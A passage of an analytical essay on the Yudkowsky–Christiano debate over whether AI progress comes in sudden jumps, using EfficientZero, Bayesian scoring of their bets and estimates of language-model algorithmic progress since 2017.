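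One commenter on Sempere's post thought this made the idea of a discontinuity nearly useless, since with enough hindsight and enough graphs, almost any change turns out to be continuous on one of them. The commenter proposed asking whether a change was sudden for the people outside the field who had to react to it. That is closer to what governments need to know, but it is much harder to measure, and the answer depends on how fast people respond as well as how fast the technology changes.

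### What size of jump the dispute was about

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, was confused by the chat. He had taken Yudkowsky to mean that EfficientZero was at least ten times, and perhaps hundreds of times, as efficient as its predecessors. But the gain was then estimated at 4x, Christiano described a history of 4x, 2x and 4x jumps, and Yudkowsky did not object. Karnofsky asked whether a fourfold jump had been enough to refute Christiano all along, and whether Yudkowsky expected a jump of that size to drive a sudden takeoff in AI.

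Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault. He too had first thought the gain was between ten and a hundred times, and he agreed that 4x over two years did not challenge Christiano's view at all. A tenfold improvement could drive the jumpy future he had in mind, but he thought a more likely cause was an innovation that takes one step of the problem from impossible in practice to possible with a lot of computing power. His example was a technique that looks like a 20% improvement when Google publishes it but turns out to let a system keep learning while in use, where all earlier attempts had failed.

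AI Impacts' history has a case much like this. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a record ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. Range had improved steadily, and once it was enough for a crossing, sixteen years of progress in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

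If Yudkowsky is right about the mechanism, the multiplier on a benchmark is a poor guide to which advances matter. That weakens Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's own use of EfficientZero equally. Karnofsky made nearly the same point, writing that if the worry is a hundredfold jump in something important that looks like a small gain in something else, everyone should agree that a fourfold gain on Atari isn't much reason to change their views.

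AI Impacts' base rates don't help much here because they leave out measures that start from zero, where any progress counts as infinitely many years' worth. AI Impacts argues that it can safely treat these cases separately, since a new ability that mattered would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for the effects of a new ability once people are using it, but the broader measures give no warning beforehand.

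### A Bayes point

Three weeks after the chat, Christiano wrote that the episode was a concrete case where his view gave sharper predictions than Yudkowsky's, and that those predictions were confirmed almost at once. He said the gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, and closer to earlier progress. DeepMind had published similar results within days, so an outside group had not pulled ahead of it after all. He added that DeepMind seemed not to have cared much about sample efficiency on Atari, since its paper on the similar method barely mentioned it. Beth Barnes, another participant in the chat, had heard from a friend at DeepMind that the company tried the idea before it was focusing on data efficiency and found that it didn't help.

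Christiano granted that if only one of the three events had happened, he would have had to move toward Yudkowsky's view. But he argued that this has to work in both directions. Yudkowsky could gain credit from that outcome only if he had given it a higher probability than Christiano did. In that case, Yudkowsky had given a lower probability to two or three of the events happening, and should lose credit when they did.

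The logic is sound, but the three events are weaker evidence than three separate predictions would be, because Christiano drew up the list after the fact. The first event depends on a gain that nobody has measured properly, as he and Yudkowsky both acknowledged. As for the second, Christiano wrote when DeepMind's paper appeared that he was not sure such a result was more likely on his view than on Yudkowsky's. He did come close to predicting the third, since he said at the start that he doubted MuZero was designed for so little data.

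Yudkowsky conceded anyway: "you win a Bayes point". The name refers to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating one's confidence in a hypothesis given new evidence. His own model had allowed for a huge jump, Christiano's had predicted none, and it seemed there mostly hadn't been one. Yudkowsky blamed part of his mistake on rushing in with what looked like a relevant result.

But he added that even if progress is jerky, it has to look slow almost all of the time, just as a market with a few badly priced stocks still looks efficient on most days. In a jerky world, Christiano would win a little credit in most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back a larger amount every year or two. Their views therefore need to be scored over many events. Christiano agreed, and said that EfficientZero was the kind of event he would want to include.

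### How many quiet years one jump is worth

The arithmetic behind this is short. Take two views of a research field, a steady one and a jumpy one, and compare how probable each makes whatever happens:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{event, if progress is jumpy})}{P(\text{event, if progress is steady})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a big jump in any year is 5% if the steady view is right and 15% if the jumpy view is right. A year with a jump multiplies the odds in favour of the jumpy view by 15/5, or 3. A year without one multiplies them by 85/95, or about 0.89. Ten years without a jump therefore cut the odds to about a third of what they were, which roughly cancels the effect of one jump.

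With these numbers, neither a single year nor a long wait can settle much. If the jumpy view is correct, twenty years will typically bring three jumps, which would shift the odds only about fourfold in its favour. If the steady view is correct, twenty years will typically bring one jump, which would shift the odds towards the steady view by less than a factor of three.

Watching more fields provides evidence faster. Across six fields, the jumpy view implies a big jump roughly every 13 months, which is about the rate Yudkowsky described, and the steady view implies one every 40 months. This works only if the fields are fairly independent, because one new idea that helps with images, text and games in the same year is closer to one jump than to three.

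This is also why single examples did not persuade Christiano. He said that an event he considered 10% likely could not count for much against him unless Yudkowsky could explain how his own view gave such events more than 10% without losing probability on "the 90% of boring stuff". Judging how much a jump shows also requires counting the years without one.

EfficientZero is hard to score even on these simple terms, because it isn't clear whether it was a jump. Its gain can be read as 4x over two years, which makes it a quiet year and slightly favours the steady view, or as 10x over one year, which is arguably a jump and favours the jumpy view much more strongly.

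The two men later found a question that was easier to settle. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. He gave it 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. A gold would therefore double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. No gold would multiply the odds in Christiano's favour by 92/84, which is about an eighth of a bit, so he would need almost eight such results to offset one gold.

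*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to a comment under the bet, the prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming. Yudkowsky won his bit, and by this scoring it counts for him far more than a typical quiet month counts for Christiano.

It is less clear what the bit is evidence for. Christiano had written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt arrival of powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He had also written that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and that the bet gave little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated theorem proving. One commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility was far too strong a response when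 neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold was unlikely.

### Why exciting results look larger than they are

Yudkowsky blamed part of his error on the "winner's curse of exciting news". The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the research results that spread are the ones that look biggest. Every measured gain is partly real and partly luck, and the biggest-looking gains are more likely than the others to have been inflated by luck.

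The effect can be large. In another invented example, twenty groups each improve a method by exactly 1.5 times, and each measurement is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The largest of the twenty measured gains will be about 3.2 times on average. Anyone who hears only about that result will think the field has leapt ahead, when all twenty groups made the same modest progress.

Luck has a large effect on Atari 100k scores in particular. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five well-known programs 100 times on each of the 26 games and compared the results with the published ones, which on this benchmark mostly come from three or five runs. Several published medians were far from what the same program scores on average. Reliably measuring a 10% improvement in the median took about 100 runs,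 far more than most research groups can run. Some of the apparent progress came from changes in the scoring. The published results for one program, CURL, used the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When scored the same way, an older program that CURL had supposedly beaten did much better than CURL.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that ignoring this uncertainty gives a false impression of fast progress. EfficientZero's published scores average only three runs, but its median score was about 2.8 times SPR's. Noise of the size they found is too small to explain that gap.

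The smaller steps before EfficientZero are much more doubtful. SPR's true lead over DrQ, one of the previous best programs, was about 8 percentage points, and SPR's median shifted by 3 points depending on whether one used 5 runs or 100. Those steps determine the past pace, g, in the formula for years of progress. If luck and lenient scoring inflated them, the field was moving more slowly than it seemed, and a later gain of a given size was worth more years. At a true pace of 2 times a year instead of 2.8, a fourfold gain is two years of progress instead of 1.3. Selection can therefore make a jump look larger than it was, but it can also hide a jump by inflating the trend before it.

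## The argument that no large wins remain where many people are searching

How surprising a jump is depends on the field's past pace and, Christiano added, on how many people were already looking for the improvement. It would not be unusual for a small group to find a fourfold gain on a test that few others care about, but the same gain over thousands of well-funded rivals would be remarkable. His argument is easy to confuse with bolder ones that use the same slogan.

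### Four claims behind one slogan

"No big wins left" can mean at least four different claims. The strongest is that no large wins exist at all, so even the best possible learning method would be only slightly better than today's. A weaker claim is that large wins remain, but not where many people are searching, because someone has already found the ones there. A third is a forecast that no large wins will remain by the time AI is transformative, meaning powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A fourth is that gains continue, and may add up to a great deal, but each one is small.

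Yudkowsky's own wording is closest to the forecast. In it, AGI arrives at some later time when the big wins have run out. The forecast also has to specify how big a "large" win is, and in the 2021 chats Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on roughly tenfold. Christiano agreed that it would be significant evidence against his view if, in the following year, DeepMind matched the best existing machine translation with a tenth of the training computation.

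| Claim | What would refute it | Christiano's position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No large wins exist | One large win anywhere | Rejected it, and was not surprised by results like DeepMind's protein-folding program |
| None remain in crowded fields | Small teams repeatedly beating a crowded field about tenfold | Held it as a strong tendency with exceptions |
| None will remain by the time AI is transformative | A large win shortly before that point | Held it most firmly |
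| Gains continue, but each is small | Most progress coming from a few big jumps | Held it for crowded fields |

Christiano still expected progress to continue. Yudkowsky asked whether his view allowed for a clever trick that halves the training time of a translation system. Christiano answered that, at the time, one should expect a twofold cut when some people at Google thought about network designs for a while. He expected such gains to shrink eventually, but not by 2024.

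He also guessed at the largest advantage a single idea could give one team over its rivals, measured as a compute multiplier. For machine translation, he thought the multiplier was already below ten and falling. He expected it to be below ten in other fields by the time they were as crowded as translation, and below two for transformative tasks. He admitted to knowing very little about translation, so these numbers mainly illustrate his view that the more people work on a problem, the less any single new idea can add.

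Yudkowsky expected more wins as big as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. He thought AGI would take at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. When Christiano looked up the original Transformer results during the chat, he read them as a 100-fold saving in computation on one translation task and a tenfold saving on another. This surprised him and he counted it against his view, but he still predicted that later wins would be smaller.

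### How a crowd uses up large wins

Christiano's argument runs as follows.

1. If solving a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually work on it.
2. Once many people have worked on a problem, a small team will rarely find one idea that beats everyone else by a large factor.
3. The research that leads to transformative AI will be very valuable well before AI becomes transformative.
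4. So a giant jump in that research, close to the end, is unlikely.

He said the first two premises are typically but not always true, so the conclusion is not certain. It also has little bearing on 2021, when, by his estimate, learning Atari from two hours of play was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. Even language modelling was then a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. He would have been much more surprised by EfficientZero if it had turned out to be crucial to making robots work, because far larger teams, in laboratories with over $100 million, were already trying to do that.

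A simple model shows why crowding should matter. Suppose that a large win is there to find, and that each team has a 1% chance of finding it in a year. The chance that nobody has found it after T team-years of searching is

$$P(\text{still unfound}) = (1 - 0.01)^T$$

If each team-year of searching has a 1% chance of finding a particular large win, the chance that it remains unfound is about 90% after 10 team-years and 0.7% after 500. A large win can easily remain unfound in a field with a few university groups, but hundreds of teams would almost certainly find it.

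The model also shows that the argument doesn't rule out large wins that are hard to find. If the chance of finding a win is 0.01% per team-year, the win has a 95% chance of remaining undiscovered after the same 500 team-years. When many people search, they use up the wins that are easy to find, but those that remain may still include a hundredfold gain.

Christiano knew his argument needed more than competition, and he told Yudkowsky that he was also making a claim about the nature of progress. He thought big advances mostly consist of smaller ones that different people find at different times, so each finder gets only a modest lead.

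Yudkowsky and Christiano tested this argument on one of the most important advances in machine learning, learning how to train networks with many layers. The corrections that training sends back through such a network tend to become tiny or enormous before they reach the first layers. Yudkowsky saw the solution as one big insight that began when an early trick for setting a network's starting values got people thinking about the problem. Christiano saw it as a collection of small insights, including shortcut connections between layers, simpler formulas for each artificial neuron and ways of keeping the signals at a steady size. Yudkowsky agreed that these inventions had not given their inventors huge jumps at the time.

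So the same history contains one large win or half a dozen small ones, depending on how one counts ideas. It is more useful for a forecaster to ask how far ahead any one team got at any one time, and by that measure this case supports Christiano's view.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the chats, argued that the same holds much more widely. He said that among the ideas people have explored so far, including those in computer science, no small set of advances has been large enough to decide everything. Shulman accepted that AI progress could speed up enormously once AI systems improve AI. But he said it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if a secret algorithm also brought an unprecedented jump at just that moment.

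Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that the existence of an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning is a fact about the physical world, and the history of steamships has no bearing on it. He was right about the algorithm's existence, but Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the historical record shows how often someone finds an idea that greatly improves a technology when many people are already trying to improve it.

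The history of the Fourier transform counts against the idea that long study exhausts a problem. The transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in everything from audio to medical scanning. The standard fast method dates from the 1960s and takes on the order of n log n steps for n data points. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms in October 2026 that take very slightly fewer steps. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the company proved in November that about n√(log n) operations are enough in the standard theoretical model, and that no method can use fewer.

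The saving is therefore a factor of √(log n), ignoring constant factors, which could cancel it in practice. This is about 4.5 for a million data points and 5.5 for a billion. A tenfold saving would take around 10³⁰ data points, far more than any computer can store. After sixty years of study, there was still something important to find, but it saves less than tenfold at any practical size. AI systems had also added a great deal of new effort to the search, and Christiano always expected big improvements from efforts that are large compared with everything before them.

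The November proof also shows that, within its model, no large wins remain. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on how little data a program needs to learn a language or a game.

### Could the decisive research stay neglected until late?

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the premise that the decisive research will be valuable, and therefore crowded, long before the end. He illustrated this with an imaginary investor who owns the evolution of cheetahs and wants them to run faster. Unlike natural selection, the investor can copy good ideas from other species, and envies falcons. Early humans don't interest the investor because they are slow. Even a thousand years ago, humans were not the fastest animals. The contest between species was already over by the time they had accumulated enough intelligence and knowledge to build cars.

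In the AI version of the story, the cheetahs are profitable products such as factory robots, and the humans are an early form of general intelligence that would make a poor factory robot. People invest heavily in better robots while few work on the general system, until it suddenly outperforms the robots too. Yudkowsky thought it possible that hardly anyone would have worked on the research that leads into AGI since a prototype two years earlier, as he thought might be true of EfficientZero and MuZero.

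Christiano replied that the story leaves out the most important use of AI, which is to take over from the people who design robots and, above all, from the people who design AI. He cared about when AI could do this, and not much about when it would make a better robot. Early human intelligence could not improve how natural selection worked, but a company can use a mediocre AI in its research department. He expected mediocre versions of AGI to be "spectacularly valuable" for research, and to attract huge investment years before the end.

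A method also wouldn't have to be the best at anything to attract money. Christiano thought many people would already have been extremely excited if MuZero had come within a factor of four of the best sample efficiency on tasks people cared about.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that could replace the designers of robots sounded like a sign that the world was about to end, or already had. The crux is therefore how much time passes between AI that is useful in research and AI that no longer needs people. Investors have time to crowd in if that takes years, but not if it takes days.

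Developments since 2021 favour Christiano on this point. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes a company that wants to build the most automated AI laboratory in the world, starting with its own research. That plan makes sense only if AI can greatly help with research well before it can do research without people. But the research that attracts the money now may still not lead to transformative AI, and if today's language models are a dead end in that sense, most people are searching in the wrong place.

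### Small gains that make something work at all

Yudkowsky's other scenario, in which a 20% improvement lets a system keep learning while in use, does not require that anyone has missed a tenfold saving.

For example, suppose a program gains 10 units of skill from each day's work, but the same adjustments to its network erase 11 units of what it already knew. It gets worse with use, so its owners switch the learning off. A new technique that made it learn 20% faster would look like an ordinary gain on a benchmark of learning speed. But the program would now gain 12 units a day, still lose 11, and keep improving for as long as it ran.

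Crowding does not prevent this, because a crowded field may produce 20% gains every few months, and any one of them could cross the threshold. Yudkowsky thought that general intelligence has a core that starts working once enough pieces are in place. He compared its arrival to adding a gear that sets a machine in motion, rather than turning up a dial so that everything happens 50% faster.

Christiano granted that methods scale in different ways and that one of them could emerge suddenly. He expected investors to see that possibility too, and to have invested far more by then than language models were getting in 2021. He said he would be surprised, and that it would count against his view, if a clever idea turned an algorithm that did not improve with scale into one that did.

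The invented example partly supports each of them. The day after the program crosses the threshold, it gains only one unit, which is not a sudden jump. Another 20% improvement in learning speed raises the net gain to 3.4 units a day, more than three times as much, so two ordinary advances in a row can look like a major breakthrough. Yet anyone who had been measuring what the program forgot, as well as what it learned, would have seen the shortfall shrinking and could have guessed roughly when it would disappear. A threshold mainly surprises people who track the wrong quantity, though it is often obvious only afterwards which quantity was the right one.

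### Why a large laboratory can leave a simple idea unused

EfficientZero's most valuable addition, training the model to predict its own next hidden state, was simple. Barnes called it "super obvious" and remembered people discussing it in about 2018. DeepMind had the staff, the computers and MuZero itself, yet it left the idea to outsiders. More large wins may therefore remain in heavily searched areas than Christiano supposed.

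DeepMind had tried the idea earlier, before it was trying to use less data, and the results were apparently discouraging. Rohin Shah, who worked there but was only speculating, suggested that it might also have hurt MuZero's play in board games, at a time when the company wanted one algorithm for everything.

University researchers, by contrast, wanted programs that learn from little play, but MuZero was hard to rebuild. Christiano guessed that, if asked about combining SPR's predictions with MuZero's tree search, they would have predicted that it would significantly improve sample efficiency but require more computation. On his account, the win was easy to foresee, but nobody had both a reason to pursue it and the means.

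Richard Ngo, another participant, objected that DeepMind believed sample efficiency and games were important on the way to AGI, so its neglect of this problem should count against a theory in which people who aim directly at AGI produce smooth progress. Christiano answered that learning an Atari game in two hours is mostly a matter of learning to see from very little data, which resembles nothing that people do or pay for. He thought about ten other problems in Atari were more interesting to work on. He said EfficientZero's success would have surprised him if DeepMind had put as much work into the problem as the EfficientZero team and got nowhere. In that case, he would have given the new team only a 10% to 20% chance of big progress.

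Christiano's defence is plausible but hard to disprove, because after any surprising gain someone can say that the field was less crowded than it looked. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event that would test the theory, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind. The theory can fail a test only if people record how crowded a field is before a jump happens.

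Yudkowsky also thought the argument failed for the software industry between 1980 and 2000, when small teams often beat big corporations. Christiano did not try to explain that record and proposed comparing predictions instead.

More recently, Jerry Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, left OpenAI in January 2026 after leading the work on its first reasoning models. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, in *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium* (2026), cites a Wired report that he had struggled to get resources for his next projects and had fallen out with the chief scientist over technical direction. Sara Hooker, who left the AI company Cohere to found the start-up Adaption Labs, told Observer that a traditional frontier laboratory could not have pursued her goals because it would have split them between separate teams.

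Both founders were raising money to do what they said the large laboratories could not, so their accounts are not neutral, but they fit what happened at DeepMind. A big company assigns its researchers to its current priorities, and a promising idea that falls just outside them can be neglected for years. But both founders found investors interested in the neglected research soon after they left, which is what we would expect if Christiano's first premise is right.

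### Quickly to the ceiling, then a new paradigm

Someone can accept much of this argument and still expect a sudden leap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two schools of thought about machine learning. The first holds that people who try to do something soon get close to the most efficient way to do it with the available data and hardware. The second holds that there are always a great many possible improvements, which take many thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency by orders of magnitude.

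Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is generally among those who expect a nearby ceiling on efficiency gains. He estimates that since 2018, apart from the Transformer, better core learning algorithms have improved the efficiency of language-model training less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Some other kinds of improvement have obvious limits. Engineers can adapt a training run to its chips, but they cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit.

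Byrnes also discusses a mistake that took years to correct, even though many people were already working in the field. Until 2022, developers followed advice that made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. He suggests that the error lasted because it wasted little money while training runs were small, and because exposing it took a series of very expensive runs. If so, many researchers can miss a gain while it isn't worth much, then find it soon after it becomes valuable.

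Byrnes loosely associates the nearby-ceiling school with Christiano, but the match is imperfect. Christiano regards a halving of training time as a normal result and expects it to stay normal for years, which suggests he does not think the field is close to its ceiling. The long series of modest gains he describes is closer to the idea of a large stock of improvements. He and Byrnes both expect that, within an established approach, no single team will find a trick that puts it far ahead of the others.

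The two disagree completely about what happens next. Byrnes exempts paradigm shifts from his rule, because a new paradigm is a different way of making AI rather than a more efficient version of the old one. He expects one to replace language models. If researchers quickly approach the ceiling of whatever they try, they will quickly approach the new paradigm's ceiling too, and if that ceiling is far above human ability, superhuman AI could arrive with very little warning. The lack of large wins within a paradigm would then make the shift between paradigms more abrupt, because there would be no long period of gradual improvement.

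Byrnes gives two reasons why the new paradigm would advance even faster than language models did. He expects its abilities not to come from training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting and improving text. He also expects it to need very little computation to go from untrained to AGI, so researchers could test new versions much more often.

Byrnes's argument depends on a shift that has not happened and on properties nobody can check yet. He thinks the history of language models is fairly weak evidence in either direction, and he says he has no experience training them. But he identifies a real weakness in step 3 of Christiano's argument, which is that a field can be crowded while almost nobody is working on the approach that will replace it. Speculative money solves that problem only if the new approach looks promising early enough for other people to join before it nears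 its ceiling.

### How crowded data efficiency is in 2026

Investors put speculative money into data-efficient learning in 2026. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported in January that Flapping Airplanes, a new research company, was looking for ways to train AI "without ingesting half the internet". Its founders were considering changes as basic as replacing gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters a little at a time. At Core Automation, Tworek was aiming for a data multiplier of 100. Adaption Labs wants models that keep adapting as people use them, and is also exploring alternatives to gradient descent.

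| Company | Stated aim | Funding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | Training with less data and less computation | $180 million in January and $1 billion in October |
| Core Automation | Models that need a hundredth of the data and learn continuously | Seeking $500 million to $1 billion in January |
| Adaption Labs | Efficient models that learn continuously | $50 million in February |

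By the standards of 2021, this field is crowded. Flapping Airplanes' first funding round alone was larger than the $100 million Christiano mentioned when describing serious competition in robotics. According to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026), the October round valued the company at $6 billion, four times its January valuation, although it had no product. Continuous learning, Yudkowsky's example of something that might suddenly start to work, is now a declared goal of two of the three companies.

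But these sums are small compared with funding in the rest of the industry. Even if Core Automation got the full $1 billion, the three companies would have about $2.2 billion between them. In January, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was seeking $20 billion in a single round, according to Rzeczpospolita. The large laboratories may also be working on data efficiency, but they don't publish what they spend on it.

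The start-ups will also spend some of their money on useful work that doesn't reduce the amount of data models need. Asher Spector, a founder of Flapping Airplanes, expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of both chips and data. Stanciuc reports that the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that Spector thinks even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable.

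GV, Alphabet's venture fund, explains in *Better Wings* that it backed Flapping Airplanes because "there are huge wins left in AI". It notes that firms that funded the established laboratories are also funding this company. GV's investment is weak evidence that the wins exist, because GV profits if other people come to agree, and a venture fund can do well out of a 5% chance of an enormous success. The investment is better evidence for Christiano's premise that a valuable problem attracts people before anyone has solved it.

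In the model above, fewer wins remain as team-years of searching accumulate, but Flapping Airplanes is only about a year old. Many researchers came before it, but most were trying to save computation rather than data, so few people may have worked on data efficiency even in a field where many worked on compute efficiency. By Christiano's own reasoning, large data multipliers are therefore more likely to remain than large compute multipliers.

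So if one of these companies announced a tenfold data multiplier in 2027, that would be consistent with his theory. The company's effort would be large compared with all previous effort on the problem, and he expects big gains in that situation. The same result would count much more against his theory if it came from a team of ten in 2032, after hundreds of groups had spent five years and many billions of dollars looking for it.

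## What language-model training since 2017 shows about large and small advances

Few research fields have drawn as much money and talent as language-model training, so it is a hard test of Christiano's argument that large wins are rare in crowded fields. If he is right, most of the gains since 2017 should be small. A large win here means a single idea with a compute multiplier of at least ten, the size he and Yudkowsky settled on in 2021.

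In an early survey quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace found that algorithms for chess, Go and several mathematical problems had mostly improved in small steps. Language models seemed to improve the same way, only faster. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues estimated in 2024 that compute efficiency had risen 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, doubling about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the ideas that produced this gain.

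### Many small gains and two large ones

They first tested the small improvements by replacing modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter language model with older ones and measuring how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. With an older formula for each artificial neuron, the model needed 1.17 times as much computation. The figure was 1.44 times for an older way of encoding word order, 1.87 times for an older way of keeping the network's signals at a steady size, and less than 1.05 times for older schedules for the size of each training adjustment.

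Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a model without the four changes would need 3.43 times as much computation. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. They also found that researchers who propose an improvement report considerably larger gains than researchers who later test it alongside others. This looks like the winner's curse again, and it means nobody can estimate total progress by multiplying published gains.

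The Transformer replaced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a running memory. A Transformer can use every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, with Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach the better loss of 4.4.

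An improvement like this is scale-dependent, which means that its advantage over the old method grows as training runs get larger. In both designs, loss falls with training computation, C, along a curve of the form

$$L = 1.9 + kC^{-s}$$

where 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor and k is a constant. The exponent s is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's computation gives the Transformer's compute multiplier at any size of run:

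$$\text{compute multiplier} \propto C^{(0.093/0.067)-1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large.

The other scale-dependent improvement was the correction that produced Chinchilla in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally.

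The fitted formulas give the multipliers below. The middle column includes the gain in the last one.

| Training computation (operations) | Modern Transformer over LSTM | Part due to the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 37x | 1.5x |
| 10¹⁹ | 220x | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ | 1,300x | 1.9x |
| 10²³ | 7,900x | 7x |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400x at 2 × 10²³ operations, which they take as the frontier for 2025. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 846x, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10x, and everything else about 2.5x, mostly from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to compare their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent improvements, Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, make up 91% of the gain.

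Nearly all of this is extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2025 extends their curve more than a millionfold. Even the 26x figure seems to depend partly on extending that curve, since an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues have revised their total for 2023 from 6,930x to 3,360x. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x.

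The multiplier also overstates what the Transformer's inventors contributed, because nobody would have kept training plain LSTMs until 2025. Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM variants developed after 2018, and some other design might have closed part of the gap. But in all their versions of the calculation, the same two improvements account for most of the gain.

### How a steady trend can hide two large wins

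If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, a laboratory that invents nothing will still appear to make algorithmic progress. It trains the same design with more computation each year, and each new model is further ahead of what an LSTM could have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of otherwise identical Transformers would gain about 63% a year on the LSTM just by getting bigger. The same series would show no yearly gain when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

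The smooth efficiency curve that forecasters extend into the future may therefore mostly reflect smooth growth in spending, so it is poor evidence that the field finds a new small improvement every few months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual formula, in which a better algorithm multiplies the value of any amount of computation, is wrong for AI because past improvements have mostly helped large training runs. This dependence on scale also matters for how fast AI could improve itself without more hardware.

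Yudkowsky can point out that two ideas did far more than all the others combined, even though the trend looked smooth. Christiano can answer that nobody gained 846x all at once. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, when training runs were small, and every laboratory could use it while the Transformer's advantage grew. Christiano's test is how far one team gets ahead, and by that test even a very large win can produce a fairly smooth history.

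The Chinchilla correction resembles the advance Yudkowsky warned about, which looks minor when found but turns out to matter a great deal. It gives almost no gain at 10¹⁹ operations and about a sevenfold gain at 10²³. But the gain grows gradually between those sizes, and researchers can predict it by training a series of models and fitting curves to the results, as Hoffmann and colleagues did.

The correction, the second-largest gain in compute efficiency since 2017, also shows that compute efficiency can improve while sample efficiency gets worse. By the loss formula, a run of 10²³ operations under the old advice would train a model with about 220 billion parameters on 75 billion tokens. The corrected split reaches the same loss with a seventh of the computation, but it trains a model with about 6 billion parameters on 380 billion tokens, five times as much text.

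### Better data is not a better learner

Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which may explain much of the recent progress on benchmarks. Beren Millidge, writing from experience in the field, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on tests. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to what the tests measure, with a great deal of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions.

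Millidge suggested checking this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation. He said he would bet heavily on the data. Researchers published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public model recipe (the design and training settings) and a representative public collection of text. They then trained many combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations.

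At the largest size, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and a trained filter picked out text likely to improve a model's performance.

If these two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44x. But the newest recipe on the newest data improved on the 2019 recipe and data by only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. The gains seem to overlap, as the small improvements did in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, although noisy scores may explain some of the difference.

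Data would probably have less of an advantage in a frontier model. The researchers scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which favor models trained on carefully filtered text. Small models also benefit more from filtering, because they have little capacity to spare for junk. Many changes to model recipes keep very large runs stable or make them possible, and that value can't be seen in a run as small as 10¹⁹ operations.

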